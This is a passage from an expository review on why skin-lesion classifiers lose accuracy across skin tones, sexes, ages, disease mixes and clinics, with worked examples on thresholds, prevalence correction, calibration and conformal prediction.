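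Fine-tuning on DDI somewhat supports the first explanation. Daneshjou and colleagues retrained the HAM10000 network and DeepDerm on 60% of the images, used 20% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the other 20%. On average over 20 random splits, this closed the gap between light and dark skin. Special training methods that added no images of dark skin had not closed it.

However, the new images also contained the uncommon cancers that are concentrated in DDI's dark-skin group, so the networks may have learned to recognise those diseases rather than lesions on dark skin in general. Each test set had only about ten cancers on dark skin, so even an average over 20 splits depends on the same 48 lesions. Pham and colleagues conclude from the study that demographic balance alone does not remove bias, because the type of image, the mix of diseases and the way diagnoses are confirmed also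 matter.

### Leaving out skin types during training

A more direct test is to train a network on some skin types and test it on the others. In *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, Abhishek and colleagues did this with their cleaned version of Fitzpatrick17k. The table shows how often each network chose the right one of 114 conditions, in per cent:

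| Skin types in training | Training images | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (random split) | 7,975 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 28.6 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| I–II | 5,340 | – | – | 17.2 | 13.2 | 12.2 | 9.3 |
| III–IV | 3,312 | 15.1 | 16.4 | – | – | 25.7 | 18.1 |
| V–VI | 935 | 7.9 | 9.8 | 13.2 | 20.2 | – | – |

On the random split, the network did better on type V than on type I, even though light skin is far more common in the collection. The atlases may show different conditions on different skin types, and some conditions are easier to recognise or have more training images, so this result doesn't mean that dark skin is easier to diagnose.

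Suppose a network recognises psoriasis in 40% of images and a rarer rash in 15%, whatever the skin tone. If two thirds of the type V images show psoriasis and one third show the rash, its accuracy on type V is 32%. If the proportions are reversed for type I, its accuracy on type I is 23%. These numbers are invented, but they produce a gap close to the real one without any effect of skin tone.

The sample is also small. The cleaned collection appears to have fewer than 1,400 images of types V and VI, so a 20% test split holds fewer than 280 of them. This makes the 32.1% uncertain by more than five points in either direction.

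It is fairer to compare each result with the top row of the same column, which partly accounts for how hard each skin type's images are. The network trained on types III–IV kept about 80% of the top-row accuracy on types II and V, which are one step away from its training data, and about 70% on types I and VI, which are two steps away.

The other two networks lost more accuracy, and by similar amounts. The one trained on light skin kept 72% of the top-row accuracy on type III and 36% on type VI. The one trained on dark skin kept 71% on type IV and 36% on type I. Low contrast can't explain why the network trained on dark skin did so badly on light skin.

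The number of training images can't explain the pattern either. The network trained on 935 images of dark skin scored 20.2% on type IV, while the one trained on 5,340 images of light skin scored 13.2%. Scores were higher when the training images were more similar to the test images, but they may have been similar in disease as well as skin tone. A network trained only on types V–VI learns the conditions that the atlases show on dark skin, and these may also be more common among the type IV images than among the type I images.

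*Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, a review, describes an algorithm trained mainly on East Asian patients that performed poorly on White Americans. The hospitals presumably differed too, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of skin tone.

The best evidence that contrast between lesion and skin affects accuracy is a small experiment with equal numbers of training images for lighter and darker skin. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* compares a model for skin types I–III with one for types IV–V, both trained on melanomas and basal cell carcinomas. The model for lighter skin did better. The paper suggests that these cancers vary more in appearance on dark skin and stand out less from it, so developers would need more images of dark skin than of light skin to reach the same accuracy. According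 to the paper, the shortage of type IV and V images limited both models, and a larger sample is needed to test whether the result holds.

Contrast and a shortage of examples may both matter. If classifiers need more examples of each disease on dark skin than on light skin, having fewer of them reduces accuracy more than the same shortage would on light skin.

### The same lesion on different skin

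Attia and Mukherjee tested the effect of surrounding skin tone alone by placing each of 150 HAM10000 lesions on six synthetic skin tones. A network trained on ordinary HAM10000 images changed its diagnosis in 19.8% of the swaps. In one case, a harmless lesion's melanoma score rose from 0.46 to 0.90 when only the surrounding skin was made darker.

After the network was retrained on images with swapped backgrounds, swapping the background changed its diagnosis in only 5.4% of cases. The choice of skin tones in training mattered little, so the original weakness seems to have been a general reliance on the background. Some changes in diagnosis may also have come from badly cut lesions, because the software's outlines overlapped poorly with those drawn by dermatologists (0.42, where 1 is a perfect match).

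A synthetic swap also doesn't reproduce a real lesion on dark skin. It keeps the lesion's colours from a light-skinned patient, although pigment and redness can look different in dark skin. The experiment measures how much the network uses the background, which is only part of the problem.

To test on real patients, Attia and Mukherjee first tried to sort their HAM10000 test images by a skin tone calculated from pixel colours. They gave up because many of the "dark" images were dark because of shadows, hair or the lesion's own pigment. Groh and colleagues had already warned that the measure varies with lighting. Attia and Mukherjee instead chose 100 images of dark skin from the ISIC Archive, half of them melanomas and none in HAM10000.

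| Network | HAM10000 training images | Accuracy on HAM10000 | Accuracy on dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 774 melanomas, 774 others | 84.8% | 64.0% |
| Unbalanced | 774 melanomas, 6,224 others | 74.3% | 82.0% |
| Retrained with swapped backgrounds | Balanced set plus altered copies | 83.6% | 66.0% |

Training on mostly light skin doesn't by itself explain why the balanced network lost 21 points on dark skin. The unbalanced network trained on the same melanomas, from the same mostly light-skinned collection, and scored 8 points higher on dark skin than on HAM10000. Each dark-skin score has a margin of error of 8 to 9 points, too small to explain the difference between the networks. Attia and Mukherjee suggest that the unbalanced network's larger training set covered a wider range of images. If so, training on more varied images of light skin can also improve performance on dark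 skin.

Attia and Mukherjee also measured how closely each dark-skin image resembled HAM10000 in the balanced network's internal features, and classed 63 as familiar and 37 as unfamiliar. The balanced network was right on 81% of the familiar images but only 35% of the unfamiliar ones (13 of 37). They argue that it is unfair to penalise a model for failing on images so unlike its training data. That may be reasonable when comparing training methods, but an image may be unfamiliar precisely because the patient has dark skin, and leaving it out would then hide the loss of accuracy that the test was meant to measure.

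Retraining with swapped backgrounds hardly helped on these real images. The retrained network classified two more of the 100 images correctly than the balanced network, but its AUC on the 63 familiar images was lower (0.676 against 0.796). A network can therefore become much less sensitive to synthetic skin tones without getting noticeably better at diagnosing dark-skinned patients.

### Sex and age

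Researchers can study sex and age more systematically than skin tone, because most ISIC images are labelled with both, whereas few skin images have a skin type label. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues used 35,884 lesions from the ISIC Archive, after removing duplicates and repeated images of the same patient. They built seven training sets that ranged from all men to all women. Each had about 3,500 images, with equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions and the same balance of patients above and below 60.

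The team trained a standard network, ResNet50, five times on each mix of men and women and tested it on equal numbers of both. Overall AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 across mixes. Networks trained only or mostly on men did better on men, while those trained only on women did better on women by a smaller margin. Results were similar for both sexes when the training data was 50%, 75% or 95% women.

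Raumanns and colleagues don't know why the effect is lopsided. They suggest that networks pick up cues specific to men, such as body hair. They tried two other training methods, one that made the network predict the patient's sex as well as the diagnosis, and one that penalised it for using features that reveal sex. Neither reliably removed the gap when most of the training patients were men.

The sex gap may shrink with more data. Raumanns and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study by Sies and colleagues, who found no significant difference in how well a commercial network performed on men and women. Most of the patients in that network's training data were men, but it had trained on more than 150,000 images.

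Age had a different effect. Raumanns and colleagues made three training sets, one with mostly younger patients, one with mostly older patients and one with equal numbers in five age groups. With each set, the network did best on patients aged 50 or under, and AUC generally fell with age. Since the balanced set didn't remove the difference, a shortage of older patients can't be the whole cause. The researchers suspect that wrinkles, blotchy pigment and visible blood vessels make lesions on older skin harder to judge.

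Another possible explanation is how the team grouped the ages. The youngest group covers 50 years, while the next three cover ten each. According to the paper, the cancers in the youngest group are mostly in patients close to 50, while the benign lesions are spread over all ages. A network that can tell a 20-year-old's skin from a 50-year-old's could therefore separate many benign lesions from cancers without using the lesion itself.

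Part of the high AUC for young patients may come from the network guessing their age. When Raumanns and colleagues trained it to estimate age as well, its estimates correlated with true age at 0.35 to 0.71 in the youngest group, and at about 0.1 or less in the others. The three training sets differed in size, from 2,348 images in the older set to 4,740 in the younger one, so comparisons between them are less reliable than comparisons between age groups within one set.

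Raumanns and colleagues then tested the networks on two external datasets without further training, using 1,179 biopsied lesions from PAD-UFES-20 and 1,011 dermoscopic images from Derm7pt. AUC was considerably lower on both than on the ISIC images, and lowest on PAD-UFES-20. The networks still performed best on patients aged 50 or under in PAD-UFES-20; Derm7pt does not record age. The gaps between men and women were smaller on both datasets than on the ISIC images, and some of the networks trained mostly on women now did better on women.

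The larger drop on PAD-UFES-20 is expected from a switch to phone photographs, but two other differences may have added to it. The study used only biopsied lesions from PAD-UFES-20, which tend to be harder to classify, while Derm7pt comes from a teaching atlas, whose cases are probably more typical. A new collection can lower the AUC for both sexes while narrowing the gap between them, and checking for equal performance on the original dataset doesn't predict either change.

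## How much does the mix of diseases contribute?

A new clinic's patients may also have a different mix of diseases from those in the training data. This can lower accuracy if the clinic sees more of the diseases that the classifier recognises poorly, or sees diseases that the classifier never trained on and so cannot name. Two recent studies conclude that disease mix affects accuracy more than skin tone does, but their data only partly support this.

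### Diagnoses missing from the training data

A classifier is always wrong about patients whose conditions it was not built to name. *Exploring the potential of artificial intelligence in improving skin lesion diagnosis* (Escalé-Besa, Yélamos and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of Autoderm, a commercial program that chooses among 44 skin conditions, on 100 patients of family doctors in Catalonia. The program's first answer was right for 39% of them, compared with 49.3% in its developer's own test. Eighteen patients had conditions outside the 44, such as scabies. The program was right for 48% of the other 82, so the conditions it could not name could account for nearly all of the loss. But with so few patients, the 95% confidence interval for that 48% is wide, from about 37% to 58%.

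Conditions that the classifier doesn't cover explain less in Han, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues (2022), *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier*. A version of ModelDerm that covers 184 conditions correctly diagnosed 46.5% of 340 images that patients had taken for online consultations, compared with 60.1% for dermatologists. Leaving out the 35 images of conditions outside the 184 would raise the classifier's accuracy only to about 52%, although Han and colleagues attribute the shortfall to those images.

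Uncommon diseases also explain only a small part of the HAM10000 network's drop in AUC on DDI. When Daneshjou and colleagues left them out, the AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.71, still far below the original 0.92.

### A broad model tested at Stanford

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) studied a much broader model in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*. The model takes up to six photographs and 25 items of patient data, such as age, symptoms and medical history, and scores 419 possible skin conditions. The team trained it on 41,290 cases with 194,461 images, then tested it on cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area that had asked Stanford dermatologists for advice. They began with 2,500 cases and, after exclusions, analysed 1,681 with photographs taken by clinicians and 569 with photographs taken by patients.

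The main measure was top-3 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the reference diagnosis is among the model's three highest-scoring conditions. A panel of three dermatologists set the reference diagnosis from the photographs and patient data.

The training data had more eczema, acne, psoriasis, moles and contact dermatitis than the Stanford cases, which had more infections such as ringworm and shingles. To measure the effect of this difference, the team drew 500 cases of each photograph type from the Stanford data so that the mix of diseases matched the training data. They also did the reverse, drawing held-out cases from the training sources to match the Stanford mix. The table shows top-3 accuracy:

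| Test cases | With the training mix | With the Stanford mix |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the training sources | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Stanford, clinicians' photographs | 83.6% | 73.6% |
| Stanford, patients' photographs | 79.1% | 70.7% |

Resampling the cases to match the training mix of diseases raised classifier accuracy by 10.0 points on clinicians' photographs and 8.4 points on patients' photographs. The Stanford dermatologists' accuracy barely changed, going from 78.7% to 77.3% on clinicians' photographs and from 87.3% to 88.9% on patients' photographs, so the resampled cases were not simply easier.

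The mix of diseases explains more of the loss when the Stanford cases are resampled than when the home cases are. On clinicians' photographs, the model scored 9.0 points lower on the Stanford cases than on its home test. Giving the Stanford cases the training mix recovers all of that loss, but giving the home cases the Stanford mix reproduces only 3.7 points of it, or about two fifths. On patients' photographs, the loss was 11.9 points. Resampling the Stanford cases recovers 8.4 points of it, and resampling the home cases reproduces 3.7.

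The answers differ because the model can also get worse at recognising a particular disease. In an invented example, a model is right on 85% of rashes in both places, but its accuracy on infections falls from 75% at home to 55% at the new clinic. Infections make up 20% of home cases and 50% of the clinic's cases, so overall accuracy falls from 83% to 70%. Reweighting the clinic's cases to match the home mix raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, so the mix seems to explain 9 of the 13 points. Reweighting the home cases to match the clinic's mix lowers accuracy from 83% to 80%, so the mix seems to explain only 3. The first estimate is larger because extra infections lower accuracy more when the model is worse at recognising them.

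Researchers have proposed ways to avoid favouring either direction. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares error rates on a shared distribution of the kinds of cases that occur in both datasets. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over every possible order of changing the factors. With only two factors, disease mix and everything else, this is the average of the two calculations. In the Stanford figures, disease mix then accounts for about 6.9 of the 9.0 points lost on clinicians' photographs and about 6.1 of the 11.9 points lost on patients' photographs.

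These shares are rough because each resampled Stanford result has a 95% interval of about five points either way. The resampling also seems to have matched 11 broad categories, such as infections and tumours, so the mix of diseases within each category could still differ.

### Were errors related to age, sex or skin type?

Rikhye and colleagues also used logistic regression to look for patient characteristics associated with errors. This method estimates how each factor is related to the chance of a correct answer while holding the other factors fixed. They found no significant association with age, sex or skin type, but they did find one with disease category, with disagreement among the panel's dermatologists, and with photographs that showed a lot of clothing or background.

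This is weak evidence about dark skin, because only 63 cases were recorded as types V–VI, and 536 had no recorded skin type. In the study's preprint, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024) report a top-3 accuracy of 62.3% for types V–VI and 66.8% for types I–II on clinicians' photographs. The gap is 4.5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −9 to 18, so the data are compatible with no gap, but also with one as large as the networks showed on DDI. Both accuracies are below the overall 73.6%, probably because the team removed most of the eczema cases to make room for rarer conditions and adjusted only the overall figure to account for this.

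A similar model did develop an accuracy gap between age groups in a new country. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) trained it on 12,024 cases from the United States and tested it on 1,843 from Colombia. The largest difference in top-3 accuracy between age groups rose from 1 percentage point on the US cases to 13 on the Colombian ones.

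Schrouff and colleagues then tested which variables differed between the two datasets. They drew a diagram of likely causes, in which age and sex affect the disease, and all three affect the image. For each variable, they reweighted the datasets so that its causes matched, then checked whether it still differed. The Colombian patients were older. The mix of diseases differed even among patients of the same age and sex. Among women over 65, for example, eczema and psoriasis were more common in the American data, and actinic keratosis in the Colombian data. Images of the same disease in similar patients also differed.

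Such a difference in diseases can by itself produce an accuracy gap between age groups. A regression that holds disease fixed would not attribute that gap to age, even though older patients would still get worse answers. The lack of an association at Stanford therefore doesn't guarantee equal accuracy across patient groups elsewhere.

### Four ways to repair the Stanford model

Rikhye and colleagues tried four repairs, each requiring different information about the new clinics. They used 20% of the Stanford cases to make the repairs and tested on the other 80%:

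| Repair | Clinicians' photographs | Patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Recalibrate the scores | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Retrain on the original data, resampled to the Stanford mix, and recalibrate | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| Retrain with added Stanford cases, chosen by condition | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| The same, and recalibrate | 85.3% | 83.1% |
| Retrain only the final layer with those cases | 84.8% | 83.4% |
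| The same, and recalibrate | 85.9% | 84.2% |
| For comparison: retrain with randomly chosen Stanford cases | 74.2% | 77.1% |

Recalibration rescales the network's scores without changing the network. The team fitted a separate divisor for each of the 11 disease categories, so that a condition from one category could move above one from another. Dividing every score by the same number would have left their order, and therefore top-3 accuracy, unchanged. Recalibration raised top-3 accuracy by 4 points on clinicians' photographs and 8 on patients' photographs. The team describes the method as needing only the expected mix of diseases, but they fitted it on Stanford cases with known diagnoses, so a clinic that knew only its disease frequencies might gain less.

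Retraining on the original data, resampled to match the Stanford mix of diseases, added at most 1.3 points to this. Resampling only changes how often the network trains on each disease, so it can't supply images of diseases that the original data lack.

The largest improvements came from adding Stanford cases. The team favoured conditions that were less common in the original training data, drawing from them with a probability of 0.7. Adding these cases and recalibrating raised accuracy by about 13 points on both kinds of photograph. Retraining only the final layer worked at least as well and took much less computation.

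The comparison with random cases helps to separate the effect of disease mix from other differences, because those cases came from the same clinics and phones. On clinicians' photographs, random cases improved accuracy by 1.6 points and cases chosen by condition improved it by 11.1, so learning what Stanford's pictures look like was apparently not enough to produce the larger gain. On patients' photographs, the two methods differed by 3 points, which is within the margin of error.

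Repairing the final layer worked, which suggests that the model's earlier layers already separated most of the Stanford conditions. This may not be true of a network trained only on skin cancers and harmless lesions.

### Cancer-trained features and everyday skin disease

Kunwor and colleagues used public data to compare the effects of disease mix and skin tone on four networks, whose weights they kept fixed. They had first trained one of these, ResNet-50, to distinguish eight types of lesion in HAM10000 and ISIC 2019. DermLIP and MONET had been trained on skin images paired with text, and DINOv3 on everyday images.

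For each network and dataset, the team fitted a linear probe on 70% of the patients and tested it on the other 30%. The home test used the eight lesion types. To measure the effect of disease mix, they used 6,517 images from SCIN, sorted into seven broad categories such as inflammatory and infectious. According to *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*, tumours make up about 5% of SCIN, while rashes, infections and contact dermatitis make up 87%.

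To measure the effect of skin tone, the team fitted probes to separate malignant from benign lesions in DDI. They calculated balanced accuracy for skin types I–II, III–IV and V–VI, then subtracted the lowest from the highest.

| Network | Home | SCIN | Fall | Skin tone gap | Fall, rescaled | Gap, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-trained ResNet-50 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
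| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Kunwor and colleagues conclude that disease mix has the larger effect in every network. Their results contradict this for DINOv3, which lost 0.16 on SCIN, less than its skin tone gap of 0.18.

The unscaled figures are also hard to compare, because random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 1/8 on the home test, 1/7 on SCIN and 1/2 on DDI. A gap of 0.14 is a bigger share of the range between guessing and perfection when that range is only 0.5. The last two columns of the table correct for this with the formula

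rescaled score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. For the cancer-trained network, the home score of 0.62 becomes 0.57 and the SCIN score of 0.21 becomes 0.08, a fall of 0.49. The skin tone gap doubles to 0.28. Disease mix still has the larger effect in this network. In DermLIP and DINOv3, the skin tone gap is larger than the fall on SCIN, and in MONET the two are about equal.

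However, the measured gaps between skin tones probably overstate the true ones. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that subtracting the lowest group's score from the highest exaggerates the true difference, especially when groups are small, because chance alone makes some groups score higher than others. Each DDI group had only 55 to 77 test images. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 65% for every skin type, and each of the three groups contains 15 malignant and 45 benign lesions. The expected gap between the best and worst groups would be about 0.12 by chance alone, compared with measured gaps of 0.10 to 0.18.

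The confidence intervals don't solve this problem. A maximum minus a minimum can never be negative, so its interval will usually lie above zero even if there is no true gap. DermLIP's interval of 0.03 to 0.26 therefore doesn't establish that its gap is real. Lum and colleagues also found that intervals made by resampling the data, as these were, often don't contain the true difference. The direction of the gap varied too, since the cancer-trained network did worst on the lightest skin and DINOv3 on the darkest.

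Using three groups is also a problem because Daneshjou and colleagues matched types I–II with types V–VI but did not match types III–IV, a convenience sample, to either. *DDI-CoCo* (2024), a study of colour contrast in DDI, leaves types III–IV out of its analysis for this reason.

The skin tone figures therefore can't show whether skin tone has the larger effect in DermLIP, MONET or DINOv3.

### Was the fall on SCIN due to disease?

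The fall on SCIN is also an imperfect measure of the effect of disease mix. The home images are dermoscopic, while SCIN's are photographs people took of their own skin, so the type of image changed along with the diseases. SCIN's labels are mostly not based on biopsies, and any errors in them would also lower the scores.

DINOv3 gives a rough idea of how much harder the SCIN test is. It had no special training in skin cancer, so it had little advantage on the cancer collections, yet its rescaled score was still 0.20 lower on SCIN. The cancer-trained network's score fell by 0.49, so perhaps 0.29 of that fall reflects its specialised training, and the other 0.20 could come from a harder test.

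The home scores may also be too high. Kunwor and colleagues list 35,346 home images, which is the sum of the 10,015 in HAM10000 and the 25,331 in ISIC 2019. Because ISIC 2019 includes HAM10000, the pooled set appears to contain every HAM10000 image twice. Splitting by patient would prevent leakage only if the team recognised that both copies came from the same patient.

The team's strongest evidence comes from another measure, neighbour purity, which needs no classifier. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, and images with similar lists are neighbours. For each image, the team found the ten nearest neighbours and calculated the purity, which is the share with the same label. They then subtracted the purity expected from random neighbours, which is the sum of the squared shares of the categories, to get the neighbour purity lift. If 70% of images show rashes and 30% show infections,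 random neighbours share a label 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so a measured purity of 70% is a lift of 0.12.

The cancer-trained network had a lift of 0.42 on its home images, the highest of the four networks, but only 0.06 on SCIN, where DermLIP had 0.23, DINOv3 0.16 and MONET 0.14. The cancer-trained network's features mostly fail to group SCIN images of the same kind of disease. Its lack of an output for eczema can't explain this, because the measure doesn't use the network's outputs.

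Comparing networks on SCIN is more reliable than comparing SCIN with the home images, because the highest possible lift depends on the mix of categories. In the example above, perfect grouping would give a lift of only 0.42.

Kunwor and colleagues suggest that cancer training discards features that don't help distinguish a melanoma from a mole but would help distinguish eczema from ringworm. This would explain why DINOv3, which had no dermatology training, did better on SCIN. But the cancer-trained network also differs from the others in design and amount of pretraining, as the team acknowledges. A direct test would compare the same ResNet-50 before and after its cancer training.

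### Ten examples per category

Kunwor and colleagues also tested whether a clinic could adapt these networks cheaply. They fitted new probes on only ten labelled SCIN images per category and averaged the results over five random draws:

| Network | Full probe | Ten images per category |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer-trained ResNet-50 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| DermLIP | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| MONET | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| DINOv3 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

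DermLIP and MONET did better with only 70 training images in total than with the full training set of several thousand. It would be surprising if more data really made them worse. Balanced accuracy is noisy here because at least two of the seven categories seem to have fewer than 50 images. The probe trained on the full set may also have fitted the training images too closely. Adding labelled images didn't help the cancer-trained network, whose full probe was hardly better than guessing.

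Networks with a higher neighbour purity lift on SCIN also had more accurate full probes, with a correlation of 0.90. But the correlation is based on four networks and drops to about 0.66 without the cancer-trained one, so it is weak evidence that neighbour purity can predict how well a particular network will adapt.

Ten images per category were enough for these fixed networks to reach most of their best performance, but even their best was poor. DermLIP scored 0.41, so it was wrong more often than right in the average category, even though the categories were as broad as "inflammatory". Kunwor and colleagues did not test whether retraining the whole network would do better.

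### Separating disease from skin tone

The two studies suggest that a classifier needs training images of the diseases it will have to classify. For clinicians' photographs at Stanford, adding examples of under-represented conditions worked much better than adding random cases. A network specialised in skin cancer had few useful features for rashes and infections. These results are weaker evidence about loss of accuracy in a clinic that uses such a network only on suspicious moles, because the mix of diseases would change less there.

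Tjiu and Lu found a pooled gap of 7 points between lighter and darker skin. A gap that size could easily go unnoticed among 63 Stanford cases or in DDI groups of about 60 images, so neither study shows that skin tone matters little.

The two effects may also combine, so that the skin tone gap is wider for unfamiliar diseases. As an invented example, suppose a classifier is right on 80% of familiar diseases on light skin and 74% on dark skin, a gap of 6 points. For unfamiliar diseases, it is right on 50% on light skin and 30% on dark skin, a gap of 20 points. Kunwor and colleagues could not have detected this pattern, because they measured skin tone only on the lesions in DDI and disease mix only on SCIN as a whole. They call for a dataset that labels both skin tone and disease and uses one set of diagnoses throughout.

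SCIN already has both labels, but too few images of dark skin. Dermatologists judged only about 6% of its contributions to show skin types V–VI, while 16% of contributors who reported their own skin type chose V or VI. The size of the dark-skin group therefore depends on who assigns the label.

A suitable dataset would include enough patients with each disease on each skin tone, all photographed with the same devices and diagnosed in the same way. If accuracy is around 70%, measuring a skin tone gap to within 5 percentage points takes about 650 patients in each of the two skin tone groups, for every disease or category examined separately. Researchers could then compare light and dark skin for the same disease, compare familiar and unfamiliar diseases on the same skin tone, and check whether the skin tone gap is larger for unfamiliar diseases.

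## Why can a classifier still rank lesions well and yet miss cancers?

New cameras, patients and diseases can all shift a classifier's scores. A clinic that keeps the old threshold may then miss cancers, even if the classifier still scores them above most harmless lesions. The HAM10000 network that Daneshjou and colleagues tested on DDI is an extreme case. In the 2021 version of the study, its AUC of 0.65 was still above chance, but its sensitivity fell from 68% to 4%, which means it detected about 4 of 98 malignant lesions. It labelled nearly every lesion benign, since its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, implies at most four false alarms among the 342 benign lesions.

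The team picked the threshold with the best F1 score on the original test images. They used the same threshold on DDI to imitate how companies set thresholds for commercial products.

An AUC of 0.65 is mediocre, so no new threshold could have restored the original performance, but the network would have found far more cancers with a lower one. If the malignant and benign scores follow bell curves of equal width, a network with this AUC can reach 68% sensitivity at about 53% specificity.

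### How a threshold fails

Suppose a network scores five malignant and five benign lesions, and the clinic flags every score of 0.50 or more. At a new clinic, every score is 0.30 lower. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Malignant | Benign | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.92, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45 | 0.65, 0.40, 0.38, 0.35, 0.32 | 80% | 80% | 0.92 |
| New clinic | 0.62, 0.45, 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.35, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02 | 20% | 100% | 0.92 |

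The lesions stay in the same order, so a malignant lesion still outscores a benign one in 23 of the 25 pairs. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 would restore both sensitivity and specificity. A change in lighting could cause part of such a drop in scores, since DeGrave and colleagues lowered DeepDerm's malignancy scores by up to 0.17 by making images pinker.

A very low threshold is safer because most cancers score far above it. Marchetti and colleagues found with ADAE in New York that such a threshold can keep sensitivity above 95%, though with many false alarms.

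Developers balance sensitivity and specificity very differently. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* reports a pooled sensitivity of 75.7% (95% interval 42.8% to 92.8%) across six results for AI working alone. It attributes some of the variation to differences in calibration, with ADAE favouring sensitivity and another model favouring specificity.

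A clinic can choose a new threshold from its own cases, but it needs enough cancers among them to estimate sensitivity precisely. If a threshold catches 19 of 20 local cancers, the true sensitivity could be from about 76% to 99%. If it catches 95 of 100, the range narrows to about 89% to 98%.

### Correcting for prevalence

If only the frequency of a disease has changed, a clinic can correct the scores without any labelled images. By Bayes' rule, the odds of melanoma after seeing an image are

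odds = prior odds × p(image | melanoma) / p(image | other lesion)

The prior odds are the prevalence divided by one minus the prevalence. If melanomas and other lesions look the same in both places, the last term is the same too. Dividing the new clinic's equation by the old one cancels it:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Melanomas make up 11.1% of HAM10000, which gives prior odds of 0.125. At a clinic where 2% of lesions are melanomas, the prior odds are 0.0204, so correcting for prevalence multiplies the odds by 0.0204/0.125, or 0.163. A score of 0.50, which means odds of 1, then becomes a probability of about 0.14. Where 30% of lesions are melanomas, the correction multiplies the odds by 3.43, and the same score becomes about 0.77.

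The old prior odds must come from the mix of lesions the network actually trained on. If the developers drew melanomas and other lesions in equal numbers, the old prior odds are 1, and a score of 0.50 becomes 0.02 at the clinic where 2% of lesions are melanomas.

The correction fails when the old scores were already wrong, when the clinic misjudges its prevalence, or when a disease looks different in the new images. It can also fail if the mix of lesions within a group changes. For example, "other lesions" might be mostly moles in one clinic and mostly benign keratoses in another, and moles and keratoses resemble melanoma to different degrees.

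Prevalence can't explain the HAM10000 network's failure on DDI. Malignant lesions make up about 20% of HAM10000 and 22% of DDI, so correcting for the difference would only move a score of 0.50 to about 0.53. A change in prevalence alone also doesn't affect sensitivity at a fixed threshold. The cancers in DDI must have received lower scores, because they looked different in the photographs, were different kinds of cancer, or both.

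Prevalence affects which threshold is best. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested this on 30 medical image tasks, none of them in dermatology. Thresholds tuned on the development data were no longer the best after the disease frequencies changed. Correcting the scores for the new frequencies reduced the average penalty for errors by 25%. The team created these shifts by resampling images from the same source, so the appearance of each disease didn't change, and the benefit in a new clinic could be smaller. Few researchers make such corrections. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

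### Why calibration does not carry over

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, about 30% of lesions with a melanoma score near 0.30 should be melanomas. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by score, find the gap between the average score and the share of correct predictions in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. If 800 predictions have an average score of 0.95 and 93% are correct, and another 200 have an average score of 0.80 and 70% are correct, the error is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036.

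The most common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by one number, the temperature, before converting them to scores. With two classes, a temperature of 2 turns a score of 0.90 into 0.75, and a temperature below 1 pushes scores towards 0 or 1. Developers choose the temperature that best fits a set of labelled images.

Temperature scaling can work well on images from the same source. *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.0091 after using it.

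The temperature is fitted to how overconfident or underconfident the network is on home images, and this can differ on images from elsewhere. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models*, trained two networks to recognise two conditions in chest X-rays, fitted the temperatures on home images, and tested on X-rays from another hospital system. Temperature scaling changed calibration error by no more than 0.006 in any of the four combinations of network and condition, and in one the error stayed at 0.181. The networks also became more confident in their wrong answers, but this result is less informative because all the temperatures were below 1, which always raises confidence.

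Temperature scaling also can't move a two-class score across 0.50, so in the ten-lesion example it would leave the sensitivity at 20%. Godau and colleagues therefore add a separate constant for each class, which can raise or lower all of that class's scores. Recalibrating with local cases also helps, as it did for Rikhye and colleagues' model at Stanford.

### Conformal prediction

A classifier can return a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one. Conformal prediction chooses these sets so that a promised share of them, such as 90%, contain the right diagnosis. This share is called the coverage.

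In a simple version, a developer takes 19 labelled images that the network did not train on and calculates 1 minus the score of the correct diagnosis for each. Suppose the 18th smallest of these numbers is 0.85. For a new image, the answer set then includes every diagnosis with a score of at least 0.15. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 19, its own number is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. There is therefore at least an 18 in 20 chance that its number is no larger than 0.85 and the set contains the correct diagnosis.

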